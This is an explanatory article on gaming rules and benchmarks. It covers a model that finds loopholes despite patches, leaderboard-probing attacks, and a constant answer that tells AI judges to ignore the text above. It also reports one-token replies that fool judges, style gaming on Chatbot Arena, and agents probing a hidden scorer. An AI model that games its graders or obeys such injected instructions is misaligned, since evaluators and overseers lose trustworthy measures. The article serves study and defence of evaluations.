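Training for ten rounds of six plans each led the model to find 61% of the loopholes that regulators later closed in the real rules. Liu and colleagues then ran five of the simulations for 100 rounds.

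| Rules | Different loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

That is 198 patches for 219 loopholes, or about nine for every ten. This ratio doesn't show that one patch was enough to close a loophole for good. Liu and colleagues also had Gemini estimate how many separate rule changes each loophole would need. The averages were similar for loopholes found through training and those found by an evolutionary search, which combines and alters earlier plans without retraining the model. But when they tested both sets against a shared, growing list of patches for five rounds, the loopholes found through training lasted much longer.

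The patches limited what the model could gain. Three of the five runs reached their highest score within the first 12 rounds, and the pass rate in the last round was zero in four runs and 17% in the fifth. But the model kept finding new loopholes, and its later plans often used the same underlying method as earlier ones, reworded to fit the patches better.

Liu and colleagues blame the way the patches were written, because many restricted the visible feature that had earned points but left the underlying method available. In the drug patent simulation, for example, the first patch limited how often a company could use a lawsuit to trigger an automatic 30-month delay in approving a cheaper generic version. The next ones limited deals that pay a generic manufacturer to stay out of the market. Later patches restricted new patents on reformulated drugs, the number of lawsuits per drug, and moving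 patients to a slightly different product before the old patent expires. Each patch blocked one way of delaying competition, but delay remained profitable, so there was still a reason to look for another.

Making the penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many of the historical loopholes the model eventually found.

The simulation probably makes patching look worse than it would be in practice. It gave plans a bonus for beating the best score so far, which encouraged the model to keep searching, and an AI wrote all the patches. A human regulator might have noticed after the third patent patch that the company was still earning points for delay. Liu and colleagues didn't test a patch that removed those points from the rubric.

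## Leaderboards, hidden tests and AI judges

Developers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, and often publish the results on a leaderboard. A high rank brings publicity and customers, so developers have a reason to game the test. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the answers secret, but every score they report reveals a little about those answers.

### How scores reveal a secret test

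Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, gives entrants the test questions but not the answers. Entrants submit predictions, see their scores and try again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that someone with no skill can use those scores to climb the leaderboard.

Their example has 12,000 yes-or-no questions. The public leaderboard uses 4,000 of them, and entrants don't know which. An entrant submits random answers many times. These submissions average 50%, but luck typically moves each score up or down by about 0.8 percentage points. The entrant keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, then answers each question with the majority answer among them.

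The kept submissions average about 50.6% on the scored questions. Each one is only slightly better than chance, but in a vote the small advantages add up while most of the errors cancel out. These are the scores one would expect from the method:

| Random submissions | Combined answer on the leaderboard's 4,000 questions | Combined answer on the other 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 54% | 50% |
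| 1,000 | 61% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 50% |

The gain is roughly proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of scored questions. Four times as many submissions therefore give about twice the gain.

Kaggle limits how often people can submit and rounds the scores. But it rounds to five decimal places, which is too fine to stop Blum and Hardt's attack, because the attack works even if scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points in this example. Kaggle also bases the final ranking on questions the public leaderboard didn't use, which would expose the trick when the contest ends, but a permanent benchmark never ends and so has no such final check.

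### Reporting only large improvements

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 1 point and an entrant's first submission scores 70.2%, which the Ladder reports as 70%. If the next two score 70.7% and 64%, the entrant sees 70% both times and can't tell that one was slightly better and the other much worse. If a fourth scores 71.4%, the Ladder reports 71%.

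A submitter now learns almost nothing from most random submissions. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so the number of useful answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. In the example with 1,000 submissions, the false gain would be 2.6 points instead of 11, about what the best single submission would gain by luck.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the entrant chooses each submission. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n). They propose a practical version that sets the margin automatically at s/√n, where s measures how much the difference in error between the old and new submissions varies from question to question.

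They used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. This suggests the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants. It doesn't show how well the Ladder stops real gaming, because the original contest had little overfitting (tuning to the particular test questions) to prevent.

An entrant with several accounts can collect more answers, because each account has its own previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. With 100 accounts and no extra data, the possible error would be about 4.6 times as large as with one account. Blum and Hardt suggest running the Ladder once for each place on the leaderboard instead of once for each team, a method that doesn't rely on each person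 having only one account.

### A constant answer that beat real models

Kaggle can check predictions against known answers, but many chatbot benchmarks ask for open-ended writing and use a language model to judge it. In AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, a model responds to 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compares each response with a reference model's and picks the better one.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a program that ignored the instructions and always gave the same answer. Answers consisting only of self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful answer imitated the layout of the form the judge reads. It contained a command to ignore the text above, then a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two blank answers. The researchers arranged the labels so that the misled judge's choice counted in their favour whichever position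 their answer was in.

This answer won 76.8% of comparisons after AlpacaEval's correction for length. Zheng and colleagues then improved it by adding a string of odd text found through 384 rounds of random changes tested on 10 public instructions. The table compares the improved version with the best verified results at the time.

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model |
| --- | --- | --- |
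| AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval's developers added the length correction to stop models from gaining an advantage by writing long answers. The constant answer was short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether secrecy would help. With the smaller model Llama-3-8B as the judge, they used four reworded versions of the judge's form to search for a winning text, then tried that text on the real form. It won 92.1% of comparisons, compared with 95.4% for a text found using the real form. Hiding the exact wording therefore made little difference, although an attacker with no idea of the form's layout might have done worse. Secrecy can also make the scorer a target. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents'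 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the main aim of AI agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed to be learning how a hidden scorer worked.

### Repairing AI judges

An AI judge can make serious mistakes even when it is given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model had begun to reply with only a phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting these replies even though it was supposed to compare each one with a reference answer.

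They then tested ten nearly empty replies on several judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, "Thought process:" passed as a correct answer 73% of the time with Llama-3-70B, 67% with Qwen2.5-72B, 29% with GPT-4o, 3.4% with OpenAI's o1 and 0.5% with Claude 4. Asking a judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote among several verdicts, didn't reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially.

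Their main repair was to retrain a judge after adding 20,000 examples to its training set of 160,000. Each added example contained only the first sentence of an answer and was labelled as wrong. None of the ten test replies was among them. The smaller of the two retrained judges accepted none of the ten on the first set of questions, but on another set it still accepted a lone colon 2.9% of the time. It also agreed closely with human markers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). As with the patched reward models, a language model trained against the new judge might find untested phrases that fool it.

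Work from 2026 still reports weaknesses in AI judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes how inserting emoji into words makes harmful text harder for a judge to recognise. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that combining several filters worked better against attacks on judges than using any one alone, but still didn't stop every attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that a new jailbreak that seems to succeed more often than older ones may only be better at fooling the judge.

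AI judges also have preferences that don't come from attacks. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges favoured style over factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following.

### Style and votes on Chatbot Arena

Human judges also favor good style. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the time.

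In August 2024, the site's researchers introduced a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it adds the differences in style between two answers to the calculation. In simplified form, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)),

where β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, z is the difference in a feature such as length, and γ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. For length, z is the difference between the answers divided by their total. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The first version covered length, headings, bold text and lists, and length had by far the largest effect.

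With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. But the correction may also discount some real quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang noted that explaining how to solve a reasoning problem could make an answer both longer and better. They proposed randomised trials to separate the two effects.

### The Llama 4 submission

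In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, in an "experimental" version that Meta had customised to appeal to voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena, which runs the site, published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In them, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

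Style control moved the experimental version from second to fifth. The standard version later ranked 32nd. The gap between the two versions doesn't measure gaming alone, because they may have differed in more than style and small differences in score can move a model many places.

The original correction ignored emoji and tone, so LMArena developed another that included them. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Under the new correction, the experimental Maverick dropped in rank and Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena introduced both corrections after developers had begun to benefit from the features they adjust for. A developer could still look for another feature that voters like and the formula omits.

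### Choosing among private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that process images. Google had tested 10 variants since January. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

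Testing many variants and publishing only the highest-scoring one raises the expected score even if all the variants are equally good, because some get more favorable votes by chance. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but report its size inconsistently. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of the findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in a later passage.

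LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would raise an expected win rate from 50% to less than 52%. It adds that this advantage disappears as new users vote.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site, submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that this difference is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. That is true, but a developer can exploit the noise by publishing only its best score. If all 27 variants were identical and had margins that wide, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on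 average. More votes would narrow the margins and reduce this advantage.

Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned critique of the simulation, argues that Singh and colleagues confuse real differences between variants with luck, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers choose their best model.

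The strength of this defence depends on why the chosen variant scored well. New votes correct a lucky score, but they will keep confirming a preference for cheerful answers and emoji. Meta's experimental Maverick suggests that selecting for such preferences can matter more than luck. Willison argues that letting companies test dozens of models and hide the losing scores encourages them to game the system, and he complains that LMArena's early replies missed this point.

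Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena said that any developer could already test several variants if the site had capacity. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. By September 2025, LMArena's policy also limited the leaderboard to generally available models, which should exclude a special version made for the leaderboard.

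### Whether new questions help

Chatbot Arena's users write new prompts every day, so a developer can't simply memorise the test, but some prompts do recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% counting near-duplicates. Large developers also see far more prompts than others. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of the site's data.

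To measure how much this data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different amounts of it. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, and on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
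| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers kept the ArenaHard prompts separate from the training data, so the gain suggests that a model can learn what a leaderboard rewards without seeing its questions. LMArena objects that an AI judge chose the winners, so the result may not apply to human votes. The training may have partly taught the model a style that this judge tends to choose.

LiveBench, a benchmark launched in 2024, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole set changes roughly every six months, according to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026). The questions come from recent maths contests, papers and datasets, and the benchmark checks responses against known answers instead of using an AI judge (*LiveBench*, 2024).

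A partial update still leaves old questions in the test. If a model's training data ends two and a half months before it takes the test, three of the six monthly batches could be in that data. Scoring the newest batch separately would avoid this problem, but that score would be less precise because it would use fewer questions.

LiveBench's questions become harder over time, so a model's lower score on new questions wouldn't prove that it had memorised the old ones. A fair test would compare it with a second model trained before either set existed. Suppose the first model, which might have been trained on the old questions, falls from 70% to 55% on the new ones, while the second falls from 60% to 52%. The extra difficulty would explain about 8 points of the first model's 15-point fall, and the other 7 might be due to memorisation.

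New questions also don't fix a judge that accepts bad answers. Zheng and colleagues developed their constant answer without using any of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, so replacing those instructions every month wouldn't have stopped it.
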